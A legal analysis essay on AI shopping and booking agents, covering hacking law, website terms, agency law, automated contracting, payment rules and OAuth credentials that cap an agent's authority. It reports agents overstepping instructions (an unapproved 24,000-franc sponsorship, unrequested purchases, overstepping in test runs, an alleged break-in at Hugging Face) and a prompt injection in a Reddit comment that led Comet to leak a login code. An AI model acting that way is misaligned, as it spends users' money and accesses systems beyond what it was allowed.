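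A sceptic could object that it is strange for criminal liability to depend on the route a request takes. Perplexity's servers determine where the Assistant clicks, whichever computer sends the click to Amazon. If the user asks for batteries and the Assistant opens her order history to see which brand she bought last time, it is hard to attribute that decision to her. The court's answer is most convincing when the user gives specific instructions and watches the browser, and less convincing as agents work for longer and make more decisions themselves.

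The distinction could matter a great deal to the travel firm. An agent serving 40 clients would probably run on the firm's own servers and send its requests straight to the airline, not through a traveller's computer. In that case the firm looks more like Power Ventures than Perplexity, and the employee's password would not be a complete defence. If the airline has merely published a ban on bots, the Power Ventures decision suggests that the firm is only breaking a contract. If the airline demands in writing that the firm stop, every later login carries a real risk of liability under the CFAA.

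The airline would also have to prove $5,000 of loss, which can be difficult. In July 2024 a Delaware jury found that Booking.com had violated the CFAA by getting others to access a password-protected part of Ryanair's website, but the trial judge set the verdict aside in January 2025 because Ryanair had not shown enough loss from the violations.

### Back to the trial court

On 10 September 2026 the Ninth Circuit refused Amazon's request to reconsider its ruling, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case returned to the trial court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. The complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). If the disputed statement is about how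 Comet communicates with Amazon, it concerns the fact on which the August ruling rests. In that ruling the court only predicted who would win, so a fuller record could still change the outcome.

According to Constantin, the new complaint relies on contract law instead of hacking law. Amazon's customers accepted its Conditions of Use when they opened their accounts, but Perplexity is not a party to those agreements. Amazon would have to show that Perplexity accepted the terms in some other way, or that it wrongfully caused customers to break them, as Blizzard claimed against the seller of the Glider bot. A website's owner can also sue for trespass to chattels, meaning interference with its property. Since *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California courts have required proof that the interference damaged the computers or impaired their operation, and a shopper's agent that loads a few dozen pages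 probably does neither.

Amazon is also in dispute with Meta. On 20 September it began blocking Muse, Meta's newly launched AI agent, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Customers who sent Muse to shop saw a pop-up warning that an unauthorised agent "violates Amazon’s Conditions of Use, to which our customers have agreed". Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta says it keeps the credentials in secure storage, where the agent can use them without seeing them.

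TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) explains that Muse runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud. It therefore doesn't use the customer's computer as a relay, which is the feature that protected Perplexity. Cooley likewise warns developers that agents without this feature carry more risk. Meta also knows that Amazon objects. If Meta tried to get around the block, Amazon would have a stronger case under the CFAA than it had against Comet.

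### What about the user?

If the user is the one who accesses Amazon, suing the user for unauthorised access would probably be difficult. Amazon has given its customers accounts and invited them to log in, so their access is authorised. Two earlier cases suggest that using a forbidden tool, or having a forbidden reason, doesn't usually change that.

Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a police database that he was entitled to search only for police work. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court ruled six to three that he had not exceeded his authorised access. The offence covers opening files, databases or other parts of a computer that are off limits to the user, but not opening permitted ones for a bad reason. The majority pointed out that a broader reading could make an employee a criminal for reading the news on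 a work computer.

The travel firm breaks its contract with the client by reading the calendars for its hotel pitch, but under Van Buren, that improper purpose should not make the reading a federal crime.

In Van Buren, the court described its test as a gate that is either up or down, but in a footnote it declined to decide whether contracts and policies can lower the gate or only technical barriers can. A website could therefore argue that its terms close certain pages to agents. In the western states it would have to overcome Power Ventures, but other appeals courts are free to decide the point for themselves.

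The other case, *Oracle v. Rimini Street* (2018), concerned the method of downloading. Rimini Street sold technical support for Oracle's software, and its customers had a right to the support files on Oracle's website. Oracle's terms banned automated downloading, but Rimini used it to collect files in bulk. A jury found that this violated the computer crime laws of California and Nevada. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, holding that Rimini had permission to take the files and that taking them by a prohibited method was not an offence under either law.

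The fifth booking fits that pattern, because the employee may buy a seat on the airline's website and the airline objects only to the bot. The comparison is limited because the court interpreted two state laws, not the CFAA, and a federal court's reading of a state law doesn't bind that state's courts.

If a website cancels a user's account, the user loses the permission that made the earlier access lawful, and logging in through a friend's account, with or without an agent, does not restore it. Eric Goldman, a law professor who added comments to McCarthy's post, asks whether websites might now sue users, including under the hacking laws. Suing customers would be odd for a shop, and closing an account is cheaper than a lawsuit.

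English law leaves users less certain. Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, access is unauthorised if the person neither controls that kind of access nor has consent from somebody who does. In 1999 the House of Lords held that an American Express worker's permission to view the customer accounts assigned to her did not cover the other accounts she looked at. Given the Act's wording, an English court could well ask whether the airline had consented to access by the travel firm, and the employee's willingness to share a password would not establish that consent.

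The European Union's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems is more reassuring, because its preamble says that a breach of terms of service should not be the sole basis for a prosecution. But the directive requires member states to criminalise intentional access without right where the offender gets past a security measure, at least in cases that are not minor, so the preamble is a weaker defence for an agent that evades a technical block.

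### What platforms' terms require

Hacking law gives websites only limited help against agents that users direct, so much depends on what a site's terms prohibit and whether anyone has agreed to them. Large platforms have taken different approaches.

Amazon's older clause prohibits "data mining, robots" and similar tools, as quoted in The Decoder's *A court battle over Perplexity’s Comet agent*, and is aimed mainly at companies that copy product listings. The newer Agent Terms, part of the Conditions of Use, cover AI agents directly and require them to disclose what they are. Since March 2026, Amazon's agreement with its sellers has also required sellers' agents to identify themselves and to stop when Amazon asks.

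eBay rewrote its user agreement in February 2026. Automated access for any purpose now needs eBay's express permission, and the examples include "buy-for-me agents, LLM-driven bots" and any process that tries to place orders without human review. American Airlines goes further by making the customer as well as the service provider responsible for having written permission.

A site that can recognise an agent can also refuse it, so a rule that agents must identify themselves can be used to ban them, even though it looks milder than a ban. Amazon's spokesperson takes the position that outside services should operate openly and also respect a business's decision not to take part. An honest developer could identify an agent by adding a name to each request, but a developer who expects to be blocked has little reason to do so.

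None of these clauses binds someone merely because it is on a website. Under the Ninth Circuit's 2022 decision in *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network*, the site must give reasonably conspicuous notice of its terms, and the visitor must do something that unambiguously shows agreement. Ticking a box beside the words "I agree" is normally enough. A link at the bottom of the page is not enough on its own, so Barnes & Noble failed in 2014 to hold a shopper to terms that he had never opened.

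Many customers opened their accounts long before the terms mentioned AI agents. The Ninth Circuit held in 2007 that a company can't change its contract with a customer just by posting new terms online, because customers have no duty to keep checking for changes. A retailer that emailed its customers about the new clause is in a stronger position. Amazon's pop-up may also help it, because a customer who reads the warning and then tries another agent will struggle to claim ignorance, whatever they agreed to years ago.

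Companies that run agents can also become bound by a website's terms if they know the terms and keep using the site. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), the federal appeals court in New York held a company to terms that it saw every time it collected data from a website, although it never clicked to accept them. A travel firm that has read the airline's terms and keeps using its website could face the same argument. The law of agency determines whether the agent's own click on "I agree" binds anyone.

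In England a business must take reasonable steps to bring its terms to the other party's attention, and must make unusual or harsh terms more prominent. Under UK and EU legislation, unfair terms do not bind consumers, but businesses get less protection. Ryanair sued the price comparison site PR Aviation, which had accepted the airline's terms by ticking a box. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2015 that EU database law does not stop an airline from using a contract to restrict the use of flight data that has no copyright or database protection.

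### Should the website have a veto?

Amazon has sound reasons to want to know when it is dealing with an agent. If the agent orders the wrong size, Amazon handles the return, and it can't investigate a pattern of mistakes if they all seem to come from human customers. Agents also pose a security risk. In August 2025, researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, showed that hidden instructions in a Reddit comment could lead Comet to fetch a login code from the user's email and post it publicly.

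The Ninth Circuit nevertheless found Amazon's cybersecurity concerns unconvincing on the evidence before it. The court was also unimpressed by the argument that the Assistant might not choose the best product or price. If an agent chooses badly, the customer bears most of the harm and can stop using the agent.

Amazon also has a commercial motive, since an agent doesn't look at advertisements. TechSpot puts Amazon's advertising revenue for 2025 at $68 billion, around 10% of its total revenue. Perplexity argued that advertising was Amazon's real concern, while Amazon replied that it was worried about a "degraded shopping experience", according to FindLaw. Both explanations could be true. Amazon's principle that agents should respect a business's wishes is also awkward for Amazon, because its own "Buy for Me" feature buys goods from other retailers' websites. In January 2026 some of those retailers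 complained that Amazon had included their products without asking. Amazon replied that they could opt out.

The strongest argument for users is that a website that lets a person in does not ordinarily get to choose the tools that person uses. People with poor eyesight use screen readers, and many others use ad blockers and password managers. If a site's objection to a tool could turn a login into a crime, a private company would in effect be writing criminal law. In a brief supporting Perplexity, the Knight First Amendment Institute and two civil liberties groups warned that Amazon's reading of the law would also discourage journalists and researchers who use automated tools to study online platforms (*Amazon v. Perplexity AI*, 2026).

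This argument is much stronger against criminal liability than against ordinary contract terms. But Goldman sees a problem with contract terms too: if many sites use them to restrict agents, ordinary users could accidentally incur serious liability unless they research the rules of every site they visit. He also asks why the law shouldn't support Amazon's wishes, since Amazon stated them very clearly. He doubts that there are easy answers.

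Under Wu's proposed presumption of authorisation, an agent would be presumed to have authority to go where its user may go, except when the agent's provider is serving its own ends. Comet could then buy batteries for a customer who asked for them, but Perplexity could not rely on her permission if it used her logged-in account to collect Amazon's prices for its own product. Unlike the August ruling, this test would not depend on whose computer sends the request, so an agent in the cloud could also qualify.

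The exception would be hard to apply, because most providers serve both the user and themselves. The travel firm earns a fee from each booking, and perhaps a commission from the airline. A provider may also keep records of what its agent did and use them to improve its product. A court would have to decide how much self-interest is too much, probably using evidence that only the provider holds.

The presumption's effect also depends on what a website must do to rebut it. If a letter telling the provider to stop were enough, Power Ventures would be decided the same way and Amazon could still shut out Perplexity. Otherwise, a small shop might have to tolerate an agent that kept overloading its server or abandoning full baskets, at least until the shop could prove specific harm.

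Users also cannot give permission on behalf of other people. Power's users agreed to promote its website, but their friends had not agreed to receive the messages. An agent in a shared workspace or social network can see much information about people who never chose the agent, and the website may be the only party able to protect them.

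## When is a principal bound by what its agent did beyond instructions?

The $900 flight broke the travel firm's contract with its client, but the airline has issued a ticket and expects payment. Suppose the agent charged the fare to the client's account with the airline. The client never agreed to spend more than $500 on a flight, and the airline never saw the contract that set this limit.

Whether the client must pay depends on the law of agency, which covers people and companies that act for others. In the travel example, the legal agent is the travel firm, whatever software it uses, so the ordinary rules apply. These rules are harder to apply when a principal runs its own AI agent, because software is not a person and so cannot hold or exceed authority.

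### Actual authority, apparent authority and ratification

In the United States, the Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006) sets out the usual rules. A contract binds the principal if the agent had actual or apparent authority to make it, or if the principal ratifies it afterwards.

An agent has actual authority if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes from the principal's words and conduct that the principal wants the act. This authority can be express or implied. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of a boss who, at 3 p.m., hands an assistant a document that must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The boss calls it urgent and picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant pays FedEx $150, although UPS would have charged $100 and the postal service $75. The assistant probably had implied authority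 to choose FedEx because the boss named neither a carrier nor a price.

*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) has an earlier version of the example, in which the boss sets a limit of $100. An assistant who spends $150 has exceeded their authority and may have to pay the extra $50.

The travel firm is in the same position as that assistant. It knew about the $500 limit, so it could not reasonably believe that the client wanted a $900 seat, even after the cheaper ones had sold out. The answer might be different if the client's travel manager had written that morning, "Get her to Boston whatever it costs."

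Apparent authority depends instead on what the outsider believes. The airline must reasonably believe that the firm has authority to book the flight, and be able to trace that belief to something the client said or did. The firm's own assurance is not enough, because agents can't give themselves authority by claiming to have it. But here the client opened the account, let the firm book on it and issued a token that allows bookings, and a $900 economy fare is not unusual. The client therefore probably has to pay the airline, and can then claim its loss from the firm for breach of contract.

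A broad token matters more in this dispute than in one between the client and the firm. The firm has read the contract, so the token gives it no reason to think the limit no longer applies. The airline has only the account and the token to judge by. By itself, a scope such as bookings.write shows little more than that the system will accept a request. Together with an account for business travel, it suggests authority to buy ordinary tickets.

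It does not suggest authority to charter a plane for $90,000, and an airline that received such an order should check with the client. The airline's belief would also be unreasonable if the client had sent it a travel policy with the $500 limit. A thief who steals the token gets no apparent authority from it, because the client did nothing to present the thief as its representative. (If the client's carelessness misled the airline and the client knew what was happening but did nothing, a court might still stop it from denying the booking.)

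Sellers will find it harder to argue that an agent appeared to have authority if agents start to transmit their limits. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* recommends that providers consider protocols that communicate the limits of an agent's authority to merchants. Payment mandates, which are signed records of what a user allowed, could do this. An airline whose system received a $500 limit and sold a $900 ticket anyway could hardly claim that it reasonably believed the purchase was authorised. It might reply that no employee saw the limit. American law on electronic transactions treats a message as received even if nobody is aware of it, but a court would still have to decide whether receiving the limit amounted to notice of it.

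If the firm had neither kind of authority, the client would owe the airline nothing, but the airline could seek compensation from the firm. Someone who claims to make a contract for another person implicitly promises that they have the authority to do so, and must compensate the other side if they don't. English law has the same rule, which applies even if the agent honestly believed they had authority.

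The client can also become bound by adopting the purchase afterwards. If the travel manager learns of the $900 fare on Monday and lets the employee fly on Tuesday, the client has ratified the booking and must pay the airline as though it had authorised the booking from the start. It can't use the ticket and offer the airline $500, because ratification covers the whole transaction or none of it. The client must also know the important facts, so an employee who boards without knowing the price has probably not ratified anything for her employer.

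Ratification normally ends the principal's claim against the agent too. The Restatement makes an exception for a principal that ratifies to avoid a loss. So if a client used the ticket because missing the meeting would have cost even more, the client could still pursue the travel firm.

### Software as an instrument

Suppose the client drops the travel firm and runs its own AI agent, with the same instructions and the same account, and the agent buys the $900 ticket. Under a comment in the Restatement, computer programs are instrumentalities of the people who use them, and a malfunction has the same legal consequences as that of any other instrument, even if nobody anticipated it. On this view the order is the client's own, as if the travel manager had typed it, because the AI is not a separate legal agent that could exceed its authority.

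The official comments to the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute that most American states have adopted, take the same approach. They call an "electronic agent" a tool and hold whoever uses it responsible for the results, because a tool has no will of its own. The appeals court in Amazon's dispute with Perplexity also called an AI agent "a tool, not a person", though it was interpreting hacking law.

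A program's actions can bind its human principal even if the law does not recognise the program as a legal agent, because people can make contracts without an agent. If a buyer can accept an offer by letter, the buyer can also accept it through a machine set up for that purpose. Some lawyers have argued that the program must be a legal agent, as *Artificial Intelligence and Agents* (Seng and Tan, 2021) describes.

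The instrument view fits less well when the machine makes choices nobody set up. The 1999 comments assume a program that works within its "preset programming", but their drafters expected that artificial intelligence might one day write its own instructions, and suggested that courts could then interpret the definition to fit. In *Machines Without Principals* (2014), the law professor David Vladeck accepted that machines were instruments of the people and companies behind them, but thought fully autonomous ones might be different. Nobody told the client's agent to buy a $900 ticket. But the client chose to use software whose decisions it couldn't fully predict, and the airline had no say in that.

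In many disputes, the outcome is the same whether a court treats the software as an instrument or applies the rules for human agents by analogy.

| Situation | Agency rules by analogy | Software as an instrument |
|---|---|---|
| The airline sees an ordinary order on the client's account | Client pays, because of apparent authority | Client pays for its own order |
| The airline knows about the $500 limit | Client does not pay | Client probably does not pay, because the airline knew that the order was a mistake |
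| A hotel that has never dealt with the client receives an order from an email address that the agent created | Client probably does not pay | Client probably pays, unless the hotel had reason to suspect a mistake |
| The client wants to keep an unauthorised purchase | Client must ratify it | The purchase already belongs to the client |

Suppose the agent reserves 20 rooms at the hotel and asks for an invoice. The client has never communicated with the hotel, so the hotel can't trace its belief that the agent had authority to anything the client did. Under agency rules, it therefore has no contract with the client. A human agent would owe the hotel compensation for claiming authority they didn't have. Software has no money, so the hotel would bear the loss unless it could sue the provider. Under the instrument view, the client bears the loss because, unlike the hotel, it chose the software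 and could have limited it.

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) retells a *New York Times* report of one such dispute, which arose in 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he could not pay. The organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

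No court decided whether Heyneman owed the full amount. He had authorised the agent to approach people, and someone who lets an assistant negotiate for him may appear to let it agree on a price. But buying a sponsorship is a different kind of transaction from arranging a meeting, so an American court using agency rules would ask what he had done to make the businessman think the agent could buy one. If the court instead treated the agent as his instrument, it would treat the acceptance as his and ask whether the businessman had reason to know the acceptance was a mistake. Yao, who is concerned with liability for harm rather than contract, would check the agent's log to see whether the agent ever asked Heyneman to approve the sponsorship.

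### Vague instructions, loyalty and outsiders

Desai, a law professor, and Riedl, a computer scientist, reject the idea that software is a legal agent. They worry that companies would use that idea to escape liability by blaming their software, much as corporations already shield their owners. But they think developers can learn from agency law what tends to go wrong when one party acts for another.

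Lawyers and computer scientists agree that nobody can write complete instructions. Outside a closed setting such as a chess game, the objective a developer gives software will leave out something that matters. In law, a principal's instructions leave gaps that the agent must fill reasonably. Lawyers handle this through implied authority, and computer scientists through "value alignment", which means training a system to act consistently with human values when its objective is incomplete. Desai and Riedl also suggest that an agent should explain any step the user can't reverse before taking it. A user who saw "FedEx, $150, because you said it was urgent" could still set a lower limit.

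Computer scientists have given less attention to loyalty. A human agent must put the principal's interests first. AI companies have mostly trained their models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and an agent can be all three without being loyal. Suppose a user asks for a record player for under $450. The agent buys one for $350 from a shop that pays its provider a commission, although another shop sells the identical model for $300. The user gets the right product within budget and may never learn about the cheaper offer. The travel firm's commissions create the same conflict of interest.

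Desai and Riedl trace part of the problem to how models prioritize instructions. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, ranked the instructions of the business deploying a model above those of the user. In one example, a shop's assistant properly declines to sell a customer a competitor's product. A shop's customer probably expects that, but a user who hires a shopping agent does not. OpenAI has since revised the document.

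Another gap in standard theories of software agents is that they deal only with the user and the software, while agency law also protects third parties who deal with them. If a human agent doesn't disclose that there is a principal, or who the principal is, the agent generally becomes a party to the contract. The seller can then enforce it against someone whose finances it had a chance to judge. An AI agent can't take on that liability. Desai and Riedl therefore want developers to train agents to disclose that they are acting for a user, although agency law encourages disclosure and does not require it.

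They are more confident about authority itself. They think the programming interfaces, logins and payment systems behind online shopping already control an agent's authority "rather well", since an agent can buy nothing without the seller's cooperation. These systems do control access and the ability to pay, but they don't enforce the client's $500 limit. The airline won't enforce it either, because it is happy to sell a more expensive seat.

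### Contracts that software makes

Every American state except New York has adopted the 1999 Act, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Section 14 allows two electronic agents to form a contract even if no individual knew about it or reviewed the terms. An official comment explains that the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. The client therefore can't get out of the $900 ticket purchase merely because no human at either company looked at it.

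Section 14 establishes that software can form a contract, but ordinary contract law determines the terms. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, and the comments include acts of the person's electronic agent. Their example is a computer that orders stock when supplies fall within set limits, but they don't cover one that orders outside those limits. A federal statute, which also applies in New York, similarly upholds contracts made by electronic agents only if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

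Section 10 deals with changes and errors in messages between the parties, and has three rules:

- If the parties agreed on a security procedure to detect errors and only one of them used it, that party can avoid the effect of an error that the other would have caught by using it too.
- An individual who makes a mistake while dealing with another person's electronic agent can avoid the transaction if the agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct it. The individual must promptly report the mistake, return or destroy what arrived as the other party directs, and not have benefited from it.
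- In all other cases, the parties' contract and the general law apply, including the law of mistake.

A traveller who types "11" instead of "1" on an airline's website, and sees no confirmation screen, could use the second rule. The airline can't remove that right through its terms. But if her own AI agent orders 11 tickets, she has not made the error herself. According to an official comment, the rule covers only errors by individuals, and a machine's own errors fall under the other two rules.

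The Future of Privacy Forum reads section 10 more generously, suggesting that users may be able to avoid an AI agent's purchases if they had no chance to prevent or correct an error. The comment contradicts this reading when the agent made the error. The reading is stronger when the user made the error, for example by mistyping a date to a provider's agent that never asked for confirmation.

The law of mistake may not help the client much. Under American law, if only one party was mistaken, it can escape the contract if the mistake concerned a basic assumption, had a serious effect and was not a risk that party bore. The other side must also have caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or enforcement must be unconscionable. The client had no false belief about the $900 flight, because it didn't know the flight existed. It mistakenly expected the agent to obey the limit, but a court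 could call that a bad prediction, which does not count as a mistake in contract law. The client may also have accepted the risk by using an agent it knew to be fallible.

*Quoine v B2C2*, a 2020 decision of Singapore's Court of Appeal, shows how a court can look for a mistake when two programs make a contract. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 a fault cut its software off from outside prices. The software then wrongly treated two customers' loans as short of collateral and bought the cryptocurrency ether on their accounts. It bought from B2C2, a trading firm whose program had a fallback price for when it lacked market data: about 10 bitcoin per ether, roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

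The court held by four to one that Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2, which made completed trades irreversible. Quoine argued that the trades were void because the customers would never knowingly have paid such a price. The majority considered what B2C2's programmer knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had not set the fallback price knowing that only a mistaken buyer would accept it, so the defence failed. Jonathan Mance, dissenting, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he considered that any trader would have seen at once that something had gone wrong.

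The holding concerns how Singapore's law of mistake applies to deterministic programs, which always produce the same output from the same input. The case did not involve an agent exceeding its authority. A language model may respond differently to the same request, and the programmer who built the travel agent probably never thought about the price of a flight to Boston. Mance's approach would be easier to apply to the travel agent.

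The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) tried to write a rule that covers both types of program. UNCITRAL (2025) published its July 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting with a guide for legislators. The model law has no legal force until a country enacts it. Article 7 attributes an automated system's action according to any procedure the parties agreed on. If they agreed on none, it attributes the action to the person who uses the system "for that purpose". An unexpected outcome is not by itself a reason to deny attribution. The phrase "for that purpose" could cause disputes, because a client that uses an agent to book flights could claim that it was not using it for the purpose of reserving hotel rooms.

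Article 8, which countries can leave out, stops the other party from relying on an agent's action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. The client would struggle to meet either condition over the $900 ticket. The airline had no reason to think the price would surprise anyone, and tests in which agents overstepped in about a fifth of runs make it harder to call an overstep unexpected. The client would have a stronger case if the agent had ordered 900 tickets.

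The European Union has no general statute on this question. The European Law Institute, a private body that proposes legal reforms, adopted model rules on consumers' digital assistants in 2025. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), a working draft that the institute has not approved, would let businesses settle such questions in their own contracts.

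*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) often appears in discussions of AI agents, though it concerned neither authority nor contract formation. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount afterwards, which the airline's policy did not allow. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and awarded him about 650 Canadian dollars for negligent misrepresentation.

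Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected that claim. The law firm Jones Walker notes that the decision does not bind American courts and arose from a simple consumer dispute. The decision supports the idea that a company can't disown its software, but not a general rule that whatever a chatbot promises becomes a contract.

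### Payments beyond the authority given

American payment law has a clearer rule for people who exceed the access they were given. Regulation E protects consumers from unauthorised electronic transfers out of their bank accounts. Section 1005.2(m) defines these as transfers that someone other than the consumer initiates without actual authority and that bring the consumer no benefit. But the definition excludes transfers by anyone the consumer gave an "access device", such as a card or code, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorised.

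The official comment applies this to a family member or co-worker who exceeds the authority given. If a woman lends her brother her debit card and PIN to withdraw $100 and he takes $400, she is liable for all $400. The bank doesn't have to show that it reasonably believed he could take that much. She can stop her liability for later withdrawals by notifying the bank, even if her brother still has the card.

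An AI agent doesn't fit the rule neatly, because Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation. A court could treat the company that runs the agent as the person the consumer gave access to. She would then be liable for the agent's excessive payments until she notified her bank. Or the court could treat the agent as her tool, in which case she initiated the payments herself and they were never unauthorised. Either way, she bears the loss from the first mistake. But if the agent is her tool, telling the bank that she no longer authorises it may not be enough, and she might have to disconnect the agent or cancel the card.

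She would have a better argument if a criminal had hidden instructions on a web page that caused her agent to send money. Under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorised if the person who initiated it obtained the access device through fraud. Here the criminal never had the device but manipulated software that did. She could argue that the criminal initiated the transfer, while the bank would reply that her own agent did. The comment's examples involve a relative and a colleague, so they don't settle this.

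Credit cards come under a different federal law, which limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. Use is unauthorised if another person makes it without "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder receives no benefit. Apparent authority again depends on how things looked to the outsider. In 2025 OpenAI's Operator agent bought a *Washington Post* columnist a dozen eggs for $31.43, including fees, without consulting him. If he kept the eggs, he would have received a benefit. Desai and Riedl note that a card alert at least gave him a chance to cancel the order or dispute the charge.

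Regulation E would not help the travel firm's client, because it covers only accounts held mainly for personal, family or household purposes.

### "The AI did it on its own"

In claims like these, California bars defendants who developed, modified or used the AI system from arguing that it autonomously caused the plaintiff's alleged harm. The rule, Civil Code section 1714.46, was passed as AB 316 and took effect in January 2026.

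Under the statute, a defendant can still dispute that the system caused the harm, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, or offer evidence that somebody else was partly at fault. Yao observes that the statute doesn't determine how to divide responsibility between the user and the developer. If the client's employees sued the travel firm in California over the hotel pitch, the firm could not defend itself by saying that its agent thought of the pitch on its own, but it could still blame the company that supplied the model.

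AB 316 probably adds little to ordinary contract claims, where a party is usually liable without fault. Its effect on disputes about authority is less certain. A client that refuses to pay for the $900 ticket because the travel firm lacked authority is arguing that it never agreed to the purchase, not that an AI caused harm. A client that runs its own agent and says "it ignored my instructions" comes closer to the defence the statute forbids. A court would have to decide whether an unpaid fare is a "harm" under the statute.

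An early test could come from a lawsuit over the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a public interest law group, sued OpenAI in a California state court on 29 September. Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that the group relies on the state's unfair competition law and its laws on computer access and fraud. It wants an injunction to stop OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation, or causing such access. Lotz mentions AB 316 as background rather than as one of the group's claims, but the statute would become important if OpenAI argued that its agents had acted on their own.

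Even then, the group would have to prove the rest of its case. It alleges that the agents "knowingly" entered Hugging Face's systems, and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused this with actual knowledge or in wilful blindness. AB 316 can prevent OpenAI from blaming the agents, but it doesn't establish what anyone at the company knew. If the court regards the agents as tools, their "knowledge" may be legally irrelevant, and the case will depend on the state of mind of OpenAI's employees or officers.

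## Can a credential carry the limits of a single task?

A price limit in the agent's token would have prevented the dispute between the client and the airline over the $900 flight. Newer kinds of credential can name a traveller, a maximum price and a deadline, and some let an agent pass on part of its authority to another agent. These credentials suit limits that a computer can check at the time of purchase, but they are much less useful for enforcing promises about purpose or wishes the principal never stated.

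### The travel contract as a token

OAuth has had a standard for detailed permissions since May 2023. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, define a field that holds structured objects instead of one-word scopes. Their running example is permission to transfer 123.50 euros to "Merchant A". Each object has a type, and the system that issues the tokens determines which other fields the type allows. If an airline defined a type for flights, the travel agent could request this:

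```json
{
  "type": "flight_booking",
  "actions": ["book"],
  "traveller": "employee-0417",
  "cabin": "economy",
  "max_price": { "currency": "USD", "amount": "500.00" },
  "valid_until": "2026-12-11T18:00:00Z"
}
```

The airline's authorisation server, which issues tokens, shows these details to the client's travel manager. If she approves, the server attaches the details to the token, and the booking service checks each request against them. Suppose the agent gets one such token for each employee it books for.

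| Booking | Each purchase checked alone | With a running total for the trip |
|---|---|---|
| $480 flight | Passes | Passes |
| $900 flight | Refused on price | Refused on price |
| $490 flight, then $300 upgrade to business class | Upgrade refused on cabin | Upgrade refused on cabin |
| $490 flight, then $300 for a wider economy seat | Both pass | Seat refused, because the total is $790 |

The wider seat might also fail if the airline treats it as a change to a booking, since the token allows only "book". If the airline treats it as another purchase, the service needs to remember the first one. Let L be the limit, s the amount already spent on the trip and p the new price. The service should accept the purchase only if

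s + p ≤ L,

and should then add p to s. The total can't simply sit in the token, because the agent could present an old copy. Somebody has to store it under an identifier for the trip, which the object above doesn't contain. The system also has to handle refunds, and two requests that arrive together and both find a total of zero.

Keeping a total across several companies is harder still. Chen and colleagues imagine a user who allows 100 units of spending for a business trip. An assistant divides this budget between a flight agent and a hotel agent in separate organisations. Each agent can stay within its own authorisation while the two together overspend. OAuth has no standard way for the organisations to share a running total.

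Even a detailed object can grant more than its author intended, because the standard's common fields apply in every combination. If one object lists the actions "read" and "write" and the data types "calendars" and "bookings", the agent may write to the calendars as well as read them. To limit the agent to reading calendars and writing bookings, the firm must send two objects.

The price also has to be a maximum, because nobody knows the fare when the travel manager approves the request. Chen and colleagues regard this as the main weakness of rich authorisation requests for agents, because agents often discover the details as they work. They suggest letting a user approve a set of bounds, such as $100 for picnic supplies within ten miles. The agent would later submit specific requests, and the authorisation server would compare each one with those bounds.

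### Passing a token to a sub-agent

Suppose the travel agent leaves the purchase itself to a sub-agent that specialises in airline bookings. It could hand over its own token, but the airline would then be unable to tell the two apart. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, provide an alternative. The travel agent sends the authorisation server one token that identifies the client and another that identifies the sub-agent. The server returns a new token, which might include these lines:

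```json
{
  "sub": "client-travel-manager",
  "act": {
    "sub": "booking-sub-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "travel-agent" }
  }
}
```

Here "sub" means subject and "act" means actor. The token records that the sub-agent is acting for the travel manager and that the travel agent came before it in the chain. The airline may use only the top-level information and the current actor in deciding whether to allow a request. Earlier actors are "informational only", so the airline can't refuse the booking merely because it distrusts the travel agent.

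The actor field identifies the parties but doesn't limit what they can do. Jones and colleagues specify that an expiry date, for example, has no meaning in that field. The $500 limit must go elsewhere in the new token, and the authorisation server has to make sure it does.

Access becomes difficult to revoke after the exchange. Suppose the client approves the trip at 9:00, the sub-agent gets a token at 9:55 that lasts an hour, and the client cancels at 10:00. The server can revoke the travel agent's token at once. But under the standard, an exchange is a one-time event that creates no tight link between the old token and the new one, so the server need not revoke the sub-agent's token too. If the airline checks only the signature and the expiry time, the sub-agent can keep booking until 10:55.

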